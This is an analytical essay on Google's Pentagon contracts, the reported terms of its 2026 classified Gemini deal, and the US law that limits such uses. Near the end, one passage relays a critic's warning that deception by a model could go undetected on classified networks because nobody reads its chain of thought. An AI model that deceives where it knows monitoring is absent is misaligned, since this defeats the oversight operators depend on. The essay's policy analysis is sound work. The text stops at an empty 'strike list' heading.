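In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including its defence establishment. Google has said that the work is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military tasks related to weapons or intelligence. By that description, Nimbus complied with the 2018 AI Principles, because their restriction on weapons was based on a technology's purpose, and the purpose of storing files and running software for ministries is not to injure people. But the description does not establish how the government uses the service. An Israeli finance ministry lawyer said in 2021 that the contract barred the two companies from denying service to particular government bodies. If so, Google had little power to stop the military from using ordinary cloud tools for military purposes.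 Nimbus later led to its own staff protests.

Google created Google Public Sector in June 2022 as a subsidiary that sells to federal, state and local governments in the United States. Google's AI Principles allowed this because they did not rule out any customer. That December the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle for the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the contract that replaced JEDI.

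The award notice, reproduced in AFCEA's *Google Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Contract*, sets a ceiling of $9 billion and an end date of June 2028. The Pentagon committed no money at the time of the award and pays only when a military unit places an order with one of the companies. According to the notice, the contract covers every level of classification and every setting "from the strategic level to the tactical edge", where "tactical edge" means troops and equipment in the field.

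Thomas Kurian, who had succeeded Greene as head of Google Cloud, told staff in 2021 that the company should serve the government where the work met the AI Principles. The contract was so broad that Google could apply that test only to individual orders. The public records of those orders list prices and cloud services but not the programs that run on those services, so outsiders cannot tell how Google applied the test or whether it rejected any orders.

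The orders on record are much smaller than the ceiling. SAM Daily's *JWCC Google Cloud Platform IL 2-6 ECMA* (2025), a republished government notice, puts a September 2025 Army order at $46,772,668. HigherGov's *HC105023D0002-W519TC25FA214*, an entry in a commercial database of contract records, gives the same order a maximum value of $3,685,628. One figure may cover the whole order and the other its first period, but neither source explains the difference. HigherGov's *HC105023D0002-FA872626FB006* lists a January 2026 Air Force order worth up to $7.6 million over three years, of which the Air Force had committed about $1.0 million by the end of that month. Google was the only bidder.

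Both orders include cloud services for classified data, and the Army's covers data up to the Secret level. Google was therefore already selling the Pentagon computing for secret material before the classified amendment of April 2026 extended the work to Gemini. Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, reported that an air-gapped version of Google's cloud had recently qualified for Secret data and that Google already held a Top Secret authorization. The Group of Nine had refused to build an air gap feature in 2018, but Google was advertising one by July 2025.

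### The 2025 contract

On 14 July 2025, the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to CDAO (2025), the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning sequences of tasks that an AI system carries out with some independence. The office also expected the companies to learn more about national security needs. Its head, Doug Matty, said the Pentagon would use commercial AI in warfighting, intelligence and business systems.

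HigherGov's *HQ08832590013* contains the award notice for Google's agreement, number HQ0883-25-9-0013. The notice calls for prototypes of "frontier" AI, the most advanced kind, for "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means the department's office work and administration. Kelly, a vice president at Google Public Sector, did not mention warfighting when he announced the contract. He wrote about "defense challenges" and efficiency, and listed what the Pentagon "may deploy", including Google's AI chips, its Agentspace software and its data centres in the United States.

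When it signed the agreement, the Pentagon legally committed to pay, or obligated, $1,999,998. The $200 million reported in headlines was the ceiling, the most the government can spend under the agreement, and it can spend far less. The initial obligation was about one percent of that ceiling and smaller than even Greene's figure of $9 million for Maven.

It is less clear how Google could earn the rest. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reported that the four companies would compete for task orders. If so, one could receive little beyond its first payment while another approached its ceiling. The award notice describes a separate agreement with a fixed amount and does not mention orders. Neither account supports treating the four ceilings' $800 million total as the Pentagon's budget for the work.

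A small prototype deal can still be valuable to a company. If the Pentagon chose the prototype's maker competitively and the prototype succeeds, US law lets it award that company a production contract without a new competition. The database lists Google's agreement as competed. Google's sales staff had similarly valued Maven as a way into larger contracts.

The award notice estimated that the work would be completed in July 2026, but the database entry, last updated in August 2025, shows an agreement that runs until 14 July 2027. The earlier date may refer to the first funded piece of work and the later one to the whole agreement. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that a Google spokesperson described the classified deal as an amendment to the company's existing contract, so the contract was still active in the spring of 2026. The Pentagon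 does not appear to have announced what happened to the work in July 2026, whether it paid for further prototypes, or how much of the ceiling it has committed.

### The papers released in 2026

More detail came out in September 2026, after The Intercept and a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, used a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit to obtain more than 400 pages on the four companies' agreements. The government had heavily redacted many of the pages. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes arrangements that went well beyond selling access to software.

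All four agreements contain a section on sharing information. Google agreed to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI and AI" and to give the Pentagon feedback on its plans for adopting the technology. The companies also promised briefings on how their models performed and how they expected the technology to develop. In return, they could receive test datasets built around military uses, the department's plans for future AI, and briefings on its missions and threats.

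Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", in classified and unclassified settings, and to lead several seminars on responsible AI. Engineers and policy experts from each company would join military staff in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis and decide what they would do. The companies would also forecast the risks of their own future models.

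Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the forecasting in particular. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when reporting on their own products' dangers, and that their forecasts so far had little evidence behind them. Her point also applies to the seminars, because a company that hopes to sell more AI to the military is poorly placed to teach it when not to use AI. But the Pentagon can hardly learn what an unreleased model will do from anyone except its maker, so it needs the companies' information even if it should not rely on their judgement.

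The contract language also bears on Google's 2025 distinction between custom research and general-purpose technology. In the agreements, the Pentagon hoped for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" to address problems in "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Refining a model for a customer's problems is closer to custom work than to selling a finished product. In that respect the 2025 contract resembles Maven, where Google's engineers met the analysts and adapted the software to their needs.

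"Autonomous systems" could mean armed drones, unarmed vehicles or software that completes office tasks on its own. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge University who studies military AI, read the papers as evidence that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The passages that The Intercept quotes show close cooperation and cover intelligence analysis, but they don't mention targeting or killing. They also describe what the parties planned and don't prove that Google delivered it. Goodfriend may turn out to be right about the later work. The parties added deliverables as the project went on, and the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Google did not answer The Intercept's questions.

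The released papers may not all be final. After The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) examined one OpenAI document, the Pentagon said it was a draft, although the request had excluded drafts and the document wasn't marked as one. Nobody has said the Google papers are drafts. They don't include Google's agreement for classified networks, which The Intercept was still waiting to receive, so their lack of an oversight section is not evidence of what the 2026 terms contain.

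### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an internal website where its staff can use generative AI, and chose Gemini as its first product. Google Cloud (2025) said that more than 3 million civilian and military personnel would have access. The system is authorized at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data, and Google promised not to train its public models on what users entered.

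Google presented the portal as an office tool. Its examples included summarising policy handbooks, drawing up compliance checklists and extracting key terms from contract documents, and Pichai spoke of "administrative efficiency". Google also gave a more military example, "detailed risk assessments for operational planning". Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, by contrast, announced that "the future of American warfare is here" and said that the software would help the military analyse video and imagery quickly, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025).

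Hegseth was promoting a launch, and his remark does not prove that anyone used Gemini on surveillance footage. But Maven also analysed video, and Google said in 2018 that Maven's data was unclassified. A task on an unclassified network can therefore contribute to a military operation.

In March 2026 Google added AI agents to the portal. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* lists jobs such as writing meeting notes, making project checklists, reporting on the data in documents and saving email attachments. "We're starting with unclassified because that's where most of the users are," Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). He added that classified and top secret networks would follow. Google and the Pentagon were already discussing that expansion,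 seven weeks before they signed the classified amendment. On the day they signed, the Pentagon also announced two newer Gemini models for the portal (Salcedo, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*, 2026).

#### How many people use it

The best-known user figure for GenAI.mil is 1.5 million, which Michael gave at a think-tank event in June 2026. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, took this to mean daily users, nearly half of a workforce of 3.5 million. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, wrote that 1.5 million workers "now use" the portal, but did not say how often.

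The second reading is more likely, given the figures for May and July. More than 1.3 million personnel had adopted the portal by the beginning of May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026), and it had almost 1.7 million users at the start of July, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). The June figure of 1.5 million fits between these as a running total of everyone who had used the portal. For it to be a daily figure, nearly everyone who had ever tried GenAI.mil would have had to use it every day.

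By September the portal had clearly become part of ordinary work. Officials reported more than 2 million users in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). That is well over half the workforce, and a weekly count is better evidence of regular use than a running total. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reported a smaller group of heavy users. All these numbers come from Pentagon officials, who have promoted the portal and want it to succeed.

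Only 80,000 people were using GenAI.mil at its launch. Constantin credits the later growth to the arrival of Gemini and clearer instructions to staff, but Gemini was there from the first day, so its arrival cannot explain the increase. Michael blamed the slow start on confusion among staff, and his department then pushed them to use the portal. The increase therefore partly reflects how hard the Pentagon promoted AI, not only enthusiasm for Google's product.

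For almost nine months, Gemini was the only commercial model on the portal. On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes this as a long-anticipated step. Anthropic's Claude was also supposed to be added, but the company's dispute with the Pentagon over red lines ended that plan. An official said that the department wanted to avoid dependence on one vendor. User counts up to August are a fair guide to how many people used Gemini, but the 2 million users in September could choose among three companies' models, and the Pentagon has not published each company's share.

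#### What the Pentagon pays

Spending records are a poor measure of how much the Pentagon relies on Gemini, because Google has sold it to the government very cheaply. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced a Gemini for Government package at "deeply discounted prices" (GSA, 2025). *Google launches Gemini for government services as new 'agentic solution'* (Will, 2026) reports that the package cost $0.47 per agency and that the deal was due to expire on 15 November 2026.

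It is unclear whether the Pentagon pays that price for Gemini. Google Cloud has described GenAI.mil as building on the $200 million contract, which could mean that the contract pays for the portal or only that one deal led to the other. If the Pentagon pays the discounted price, Google is supplying a workforce of millions for almost nothing, presumably hoping that they will come to depend on Gemini and that the Pentagon will pay full price later. That strategy is riskier than it looked in December 2025, because two rivals have since joined the portal.

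### Uses and terms that remain unknown

A user count gives the same weight to a clerk who fills in a travel form as to a planner who asks Gemini to assess the risks of an operation. Officials have mentioned job descriptions and reports to Congress as uses of the portal. Google's own list of its government work, in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, includes logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. These uses are probably typical, because most people in any army do support work and an unclassified network is an unlikely place to plan a strike. But the officials and Google chose their own examples, and a rare use could matter far more than thousands of routine ones.

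Google may know more than the public does about how the military uses Gemini. GenAI.mil's Gemini service runs on Google's own cloud, so the company is not cut off from it as it would be from an air-gapped model. However, the Pentagon has controls that protect its data there, and neither side has explained how much Google's staff can see. Neither has published a breakdown of use by task, which would answer most of these questions without revealing individual requests.

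Poulson reports that the Trump administration has begun to phase out anonymous access to the older federal database of other transaction agreements, which he describes as the main public source on more than $100 billion in military AI contracts. Toh and Ayoub's study for the Brennan Center concluded that it is hard to find even basic facts about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting and whether they are safe and effective. Without such records, The Intercept had to sue to learn about seminars and tabletop exercises.

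The terms of use for the unclassified work are equally uncertain. According to some press reports, Google had accepted "all lawful purposes" for that work before it signed the classified amendment. This is plausible, because Vincent writes that the Pentagon demanded the right to use any generative AI product it bought for whatever its leaders considered lawful, and the department kept expanding Gemini's role on GenAI.mil in March and April 2026 while shutting Anthropic out. But Gemini had been on the portal since December, before the dispute with Anthropic became public, and could have stayed there under its original terms. The Intercept reports no "all lawful purposes" clause in the Google papers, although one could be in the redacted parts. If Google had already agreed to the wording for unclassified networks, its main concession in April 2026 was to extend it to classified ones.

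## The reported terms of the classified Gemini deal

Neither Google nor the Pentagon has published the classified amendment. The Information, a technology news site, obtained a few leaked sentences from it, and the two sides later confirmed some of the facts. The leaked sentences place clear duties on Google and hardly any on the Pentagon, although other parts of the document could change that balance.

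### From the signing to the announcement of 1 May

A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the two sides signed at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April 2026. Staff had sent Pichai their letter against classified work the same day. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Google never announced the deal internally, and that he learned of it at 11:45 that night from a group chat on Signal.

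The Information broke the news overnight. Reuters, which could not yet verify the story, relayed it in *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (Shah, 2026). But a Google Public Sector spokesperson had already told The Information that the new agreement amended an existing contract. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* identifies that contract as the $200 million one. On Tuesday, a Pentagon official confirmed the deal to Bloomberg. Another official, in the research and engineering office, told the Washington Examiner that the agreement included the "lawful use" language.

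On Friday 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put commercial AI on its classified networks. News reports differ on the number. The morning press release listed seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) also gave seven. The Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later, as Breaking Defense noted in an update to *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The current release, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists all eight.

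The companies did not all sign that day. Google had signed its amendment four days earlier, and a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the others were still finalising details. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, the networks for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon did not announce when the models would be available there, or whether it would pay for them and how much.

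### How much of the text is public

| Subject | Reported term | How the public knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "any lawful government purpose" | Leaked wording; a Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language |
| Surveillance and weapons | "not intended for, and should not be used for" | Leaked wording; Google expressed a similar position in its own statement |
| Military decisions | No "right to control or veto" | Leaked wording |
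| Safety filters | Google helps to adjust them at the government's request | Paraphrase of the leak |
| Form of access | API access to commercial models | Google's spokesperson |

The first term probably has a second set of sources. GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes* attributes a slightly different phrase, "any lawful governmental purpose", to people with knowledge of the deal. The filter term is the least certain, because the news reports do not quote it.

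Members of Congress have complained that they know little more than the public. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth on 6 July that the Pentagon had given no details of the contracts beyond permission for "lawful operational use". She asked for the full language agreed with all eight companies, including changes proposed during negotiations, and asked whether they had all accepted the same terms.

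By September 2026, The Intercept's lawsuit had produced only OpenAI's contract for classified networks, and the government does not appear to have released Google's since. The full details of Google's contract are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. That would explain some of the delay, but the government released OpenAI's contract with parts blacked out.

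### The licence for any lawful purpose

The any-lawful-use clause is a licence that obliges Google to let the government use Gemini for whatever the law allows. Google would therefore break the contract if it blocked a lawful use that it found objectionable. The government would exceed the licence if it used the model unlawfully.

The reported text does not specify who decides whether a use is lawful. The Pentagon's lawyers would presumably decide first, and Google could dispute their decision only if it found out about the use. How much the clause allows depends on what US law forbids, and Warren points out that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The word "government" also appears broader than "military", although another part of the contract may restrict who can use the system.

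In defense of this arrangement, Pentagon officials say they do not want to use AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to the Washington Examiner, but they refuse to give private companies the final say over how the military uses their products. That position has a reasonable democratic argument behind it, because voters can remove a government but not Google's management. The argument depends on someone outside the Pentagon being able to check what it does, and Warren's letter suggests that Congress could not in July.

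### The sentence on surveillance and autonomous weapons

One leaked sentence covers mass surveillance inside the United States and autonomous weapons, and it counts "target selection" under weapons. In it, the parties reportedly agree that Gemini "is not intended for, and should not be used for" these purposes. The same sentence adds the qualification "without appropriate human oversight and control".

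Some journalists missed this sentence on the first day. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported that the deal had no carve-outs of the kind Anthropic had insisted on. Engadget's headline referred to "unfettered access", although the article reported the oversight wording. The text Shah quotes shows that the amendment does mention both subjects. But The Next Web was nearly right about the effect, because a real carve-out would exclude these uses from the licence, for example by allowing every lawful purpose "except" them.

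The sentence records an agreement between both sides but appears to impose no duty. Lawyers usually write "shall" or "must not" to create an obligation, while "should not" normally expresses a recommendation. "Not intended for" describes the product, much like a warning label, which may help a manufacturer deny responsibility for misuse but does not prevent it. Experts Nolan consulted concluded that the sentence imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, told her that Google's deal lacks even the partial guarantee on domestic surveillance that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain.

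Even if a court read the sentence as a promise, Google would struggle to prove that the Pentagon had broken it. Suppose Gemini ranks 200 people as possible targets and an officer approves each name after a two-second look. A human has controlled every decision, at least formally, so Google would have to argue that this oversight was not "appropriate", a word the reported text does not define. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for such cases, because an operator with less time "can collapse into a rubber-stamping function". Without such a rule, the Pentagon can treat a very quick approval as sufficient.

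The sentence is also ambiguous, because "without appropriate human oversight and control" could apply only to autonomous weapons or to mass surveillance as well. On the first reading, mass surveillance of Americans is ruled out altogether. On the second, the parties accept it if it has appropriate human oversight and control. Google's public statement has the same ambiguity. Axios summarises the company's position as "no AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance", which is stricter than Google's own wording.

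Before the signing, The Information reported that Google itself had proposed language to prevent domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight and control, so the Pentagon did not impose that qualifier. The available accounts do not show whether Google also proposed the weak "should not", or asked for a firm prohibition and gave it up in the negotiations. Warren has requested the proposed changes, and an answer from the Pentagon would settle the question.

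The sentence may still have some use. An official who has doubts about a project could cite it to a superior, and Google could cite it when arguing about what the rest of the contract means. But in both cases the Pentagon could disagree and carry on.

### Vetoes and safety filters

Under another reported clause, the agreement "does not confer any right to control or veto" lawful operational decisions by the government. This clause does not require either side to do anything, so it is hard to imagine how either could breach it. It is meant to stop Google from claiming later that another part of the contract gave it a say. If Google learned that the military was using Gemini to choose targets with little supervision, it could object, but it could not cite the sentence on autonomous weapons as giving it a right to stop the operation.

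The clause covers only "lawful" decisions, so Google keeps whatever rights it may have over unlawful ones, though it would first need evidence that a decision was unlawful. Google may also be able to leave when the contract ends, as it did with Maven. The public does not know whether it can end the agreement early. A right to do so could matter more than a veto, since a supplier that can withdraw at short notice has some bargaining power even without control over individual decisions.

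The filter term differs in requiring Google to act. Shah reports that Google must help adjust its AI safety settings and filters when the government asks. AI companies train their models to refuse certain requests, and many also run separate software that checks the model's inputs and outputs. They can change these checks or their thresholds fairly easily, but changing what a model has learned to refuse usually takes more training.

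Some adjustment of the filters makes sense for any military customer. A filter made for the public might block questions about nerve agents from an army doctor treating a casualty, or questions about detonators from a bomb-disposal team. If a vendor refused to change such settings, the Pentagon's tool would fail when soldiers needed it.

Critics worry that the reported duty extends beyond cases like these. On Bullock's reading, Google must remove any technical safeguard that prevents the government from doing something lawful. Google would then breach the contract by refusing, even if the safeguard existed to prevent mass surveillance. Google could reply that the parties agreed the system should not be used for that purpose, but the Pentagon could answer that "should not" is only advice and that Google has no veto.

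Bullock may be right, but news reports describe the duty differently. Shah writes that Google must "help" with adjustments, while Axios writes that Google agreed to adjust its settings on request. A duty to help could leave Google some choice about how far to go. The exact wording would settle this, but it is not public. Axios contrasts the term with OpenAI's claim to keep "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms, so the Pentagon has apparently accepted a weaker commitment from OpenAI.

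### What "API access" means on a classified network

Google has stressed that it provides the Pentagon with "API access". An application programming interface (API) is a set of rules for sending requests from one program to another. On the ordinary commercial service, a customer's program sends a prompt to Google's data centre, where the model runs and returns an answer. Google keeps the model and can record requests, check them for abuse and close the account of a customer who breaks the rules.

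The last part of that description may not hold on an isolated network. A secret prompt cannot travel over the internet to a commercial data centre, so the model has to run on machines within the protected environment. Software there can still reach the model through an API, because the term describes how programs connect and doesn't specify where the machines are or who can read the requests. Google's spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the access was to commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure". "Including" allows for other locations, and Google's own infrastructure could mean servers that the company has installed behind an air gap.

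Turner's essay, published on 15 July 2026, gives the most detailed account of how this might work. He writes that management reassured staff with the phrase "API access", which he calls technically true but misleading. He guesses that Google delivers one or more servers to a secure government computing cluster with no connection back to the company, and that the servers offer Gemini through an API. He does not claim to have seen the technical plans. His guess is probably right in outline, because it fits the rules for classified networks and the air-gapped products that Google already sells, but Google has not confirmed it.

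Anthropic's experience supports the point that a company may not be able to see how its models are used on classified networks. Its model Claude was already in use on such networks as part of Palantir's Maven software. After a US airstrike killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike. According to The Intercept, Amodei answered that he did not know.

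A vendor could still oversee the use of its model on an air-gapped network if engineers with security clearances worked on site or the military gave it selected records. OpenAI's contract, for example, provides for company engineers to work alongside military users. The reported parts of Google's amendment mention neither arrangement, so whether anyone at Google can see how the military uses Gemini depends on terms that are still secret or on the Pentagon's goodwill.

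Turner also warns that a model's own deception could go unnoticed on a classified network. Developers check advanced models for deception partly by reading the "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. He argues that Google's own case for the safety of its models would rely heavily on such monitoring, and that by default a classified site will have nobody trained to do it. He hopes the military will develop the skill itself, with help from the government's AI testing centre, rather than have Google's engineers read military secrets. He cites no evidence that a model has deceived anyone on these networks, and the Pentagon may already have trained monitors there.

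### Google's defence and the critics' answer

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, replied to the staff protest in a memo on Tuesday 28 April. The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports his argument that working with governments, including on national security, would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies". He told staff that Google "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. Miller's *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (2026) describes the memo as a defence of the contract. But a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement, and that many colleagues still did not know one existed. Both accounts can be true, since Walker could defend military work in general without confirming the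 new agreement.

Google's spokesperson told the press that the company was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of AI and cloud firms that support national security, and that it considered API access on "industry-standard practices and terms" a responsible way to provide that support. The spokesperson said Google remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight.

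The claim of a consensus is partly true. Pentagon officials say they do not want to do either of these things, and the other AI companies say they oppose them. But Anthropic lost its place on the classified networks because it insisted that its contract prohibit both, and the Pentagon would not accept that. The two sides agree about what is desirable but disagree about whether a vendor may enforce it, and Google's statement covers only the point of agreement.

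Calling the terms "industry-standard" is also a weaker defence than it sounds. When Google signed, only OpenAI and xAI were known to have accepted comparable terms for classified work, and OpenAI says it kept control of its safety mechanisms. Turner argues that Google helped make these terms the standard by accepting them. Each company that signs makes it easier for the Pentagon to ask the next one for the same terms, and harder for that company to call the request unusual.

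Turner's post on X after the signing is the best-known statement of the critics' view. He wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". His reading of the sentence on surveillance and weapons is the more convincing one. As quoted, that sentence does not clearly forbid anything, and the no-veto clause gives Google no way to act on it. Google did not claim in its April statements that the limits were binding. But "no legal restrictions" goes a little too far for the contract as a whole, because the government still has no licence for unlawful uses, and an unpublished section could contain firmer limits, though Google has had a strong reason since April to mention any such limits, at least in general terms.

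## What US law allows when a contract permits any lawful use

The classified amendment lets the government use Gemini for any lawful purpose, so US law sets the main limits. It places few limits on weapons. No law prohibits autonomous weapons, as Warren noted, and the most detailed rules are in a policy the Pentagon wrote for itself. Surveillance law is older and more extensive, but Congress and the courts developed most of it before agencies could buy records of people's movements from data brokers.

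### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon counts as autonomous even if a person supervises it and can stop it.

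A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control of the selection. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model.

Both kinds of weapon must be designed to let the people who command and operate them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not define "appropriate", set a minimum time for a decision, or require a person to approve each attack. In the NOTUS article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The text doesn't support that, because it allows senior officials to approve weapons that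 choose and attack targets on their own.

Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The officials check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that it will stop or prompt for instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review, nor do some supervised defensive systems, such as those that protect a base or a ship from incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need".

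The directive binds only the Pentagon. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard's Human Rights Clinic, notes that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad, or to law enforcement. This could matter for Gemini because the reported licence covers any lawful "government" purpose.

The Pentagon can also change the directive without a vote in Congress. It left the 2023 text unchanged through 2025, but on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He also ordered an annual review, which puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so it is unclear whether it met the 3 September deadline.

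A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth about the risks a rapid update would pose to US troops and allies. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce those risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, was less worried. He told NOTUS that his team had drafted it to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. The military has good reason to want them, but a weapon that works perfectly can still kill the wrong people if nobody checked the choice of target.

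### Surveillance and bought data

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and the government often needs a judge's warrant to conduct a search. For decades courts held that people give up much of this protection when they hand information to a company, as callers do with the numbers they dial. The Supreme Court narrowed that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained months of a suspect's phone-location records without a warrant, and the court ruled that they had needed one because such records reveal so much about a person's life.

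The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) governs much of the government's national security surveillance. Congress passed it in 1978, after a Senate inquiry exposed domestic spying by the CIA and the FBI. An agency generally needs an order from a special court to wiretap someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence.

These protections mainly concern information that the government intercepts or compels somebody to hand over, but the government can also buy information. Phone apps collect their users' locations, and brokers sell the records to advertisers and government agencies. The police in *Carpenter* had used court orders to get location records, and the ruling did not settle whether an agency needs a warrant to buy similar ones. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden's office in January 2021 that it did not think it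 needed a warrant for commercial data. Its staff needed special permission to search the locations of phones in the United States, and had received it five times in two and a half years. This was an internal rule, which the agency could relax. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate did not pass it.

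A file of location data is a list of device numbers, times and coordinates. To turn it into a profile, an analyst finds where a phone spends each night, matches that address to a name, and then looks at where else the phone goes, such as a clinic, a mosque or a political meeting. The time this takes for each phone used to limit how many people an agency could profile. A model like Gemini could write code that does it for every phone in a city and then summarise the results. The law on buying such data sets no clear limit on how many people an agency can profile.

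Until June 2026, published guidance under President Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. That month, President Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which adds little to existing law, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

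### Two uses under three tests

Two invented cases show how much depends on the choice of test.

| Test | Profiles of US residents from bought location data | Strike targets that an officer approves in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| AI Principles of 2018 | Google would arguably have to refuse | Google would have to refuse to build the system; less clear if the Pentagon builds it with Gemini |
| Classified amendment, as reported | Permits it if lawful, but advises against "mass" surveillance | Permits it if lawful, but advises against it without "appropriate" oversight |
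| Current law | Probably permits it for an authorised mission | Directive 3000.09 permits the system; the law of war may forbid a particular strike |

#### The location profiles

Suppose a military intelligence unit suspects that a foreign government is funding a protest group. The unit buys a year of phone location data for one US city, and an analyst asks Gemini to identify everyone who attended the group's meetings and describe their habits.

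In 2018 Google promised not to supply technology for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", but it never said which norms it meant. Human rights treaties protect people from arbitrary interference with their privacy, and profiling hundreds of people because a few may have foreign backers looks arbitrary. The Pentagon could answer that it had bought the data legally and had a real security concern. The promise would therefore have given Google grounds to refuse the work, but would not clearly have required it to.

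Under the reported 2026 terms, the unit may go ahead if the work is lawful. The parties agreed that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, but the reported text doesn't define "mass". A few hundred profiles may not count as mass surveillance, even though the unit had to search the whole city's data to produce them. Google has no right to veto the work even if they do count.

Current law would probably allow the purchase, because the suspicion of foreign funding gives the unit an intelligence purpose. The justification would be weaker if the unit had chosen the group only for its politics. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally stops agencies from keeping records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions, including one for authorised law enforcement. A court might also extend *Carpenter* to bought data. But someone would have to sue, and the people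 in the profiles would probably never learn that the profiles exist. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to FISA surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to have intercepted their messages.

#### The strike list

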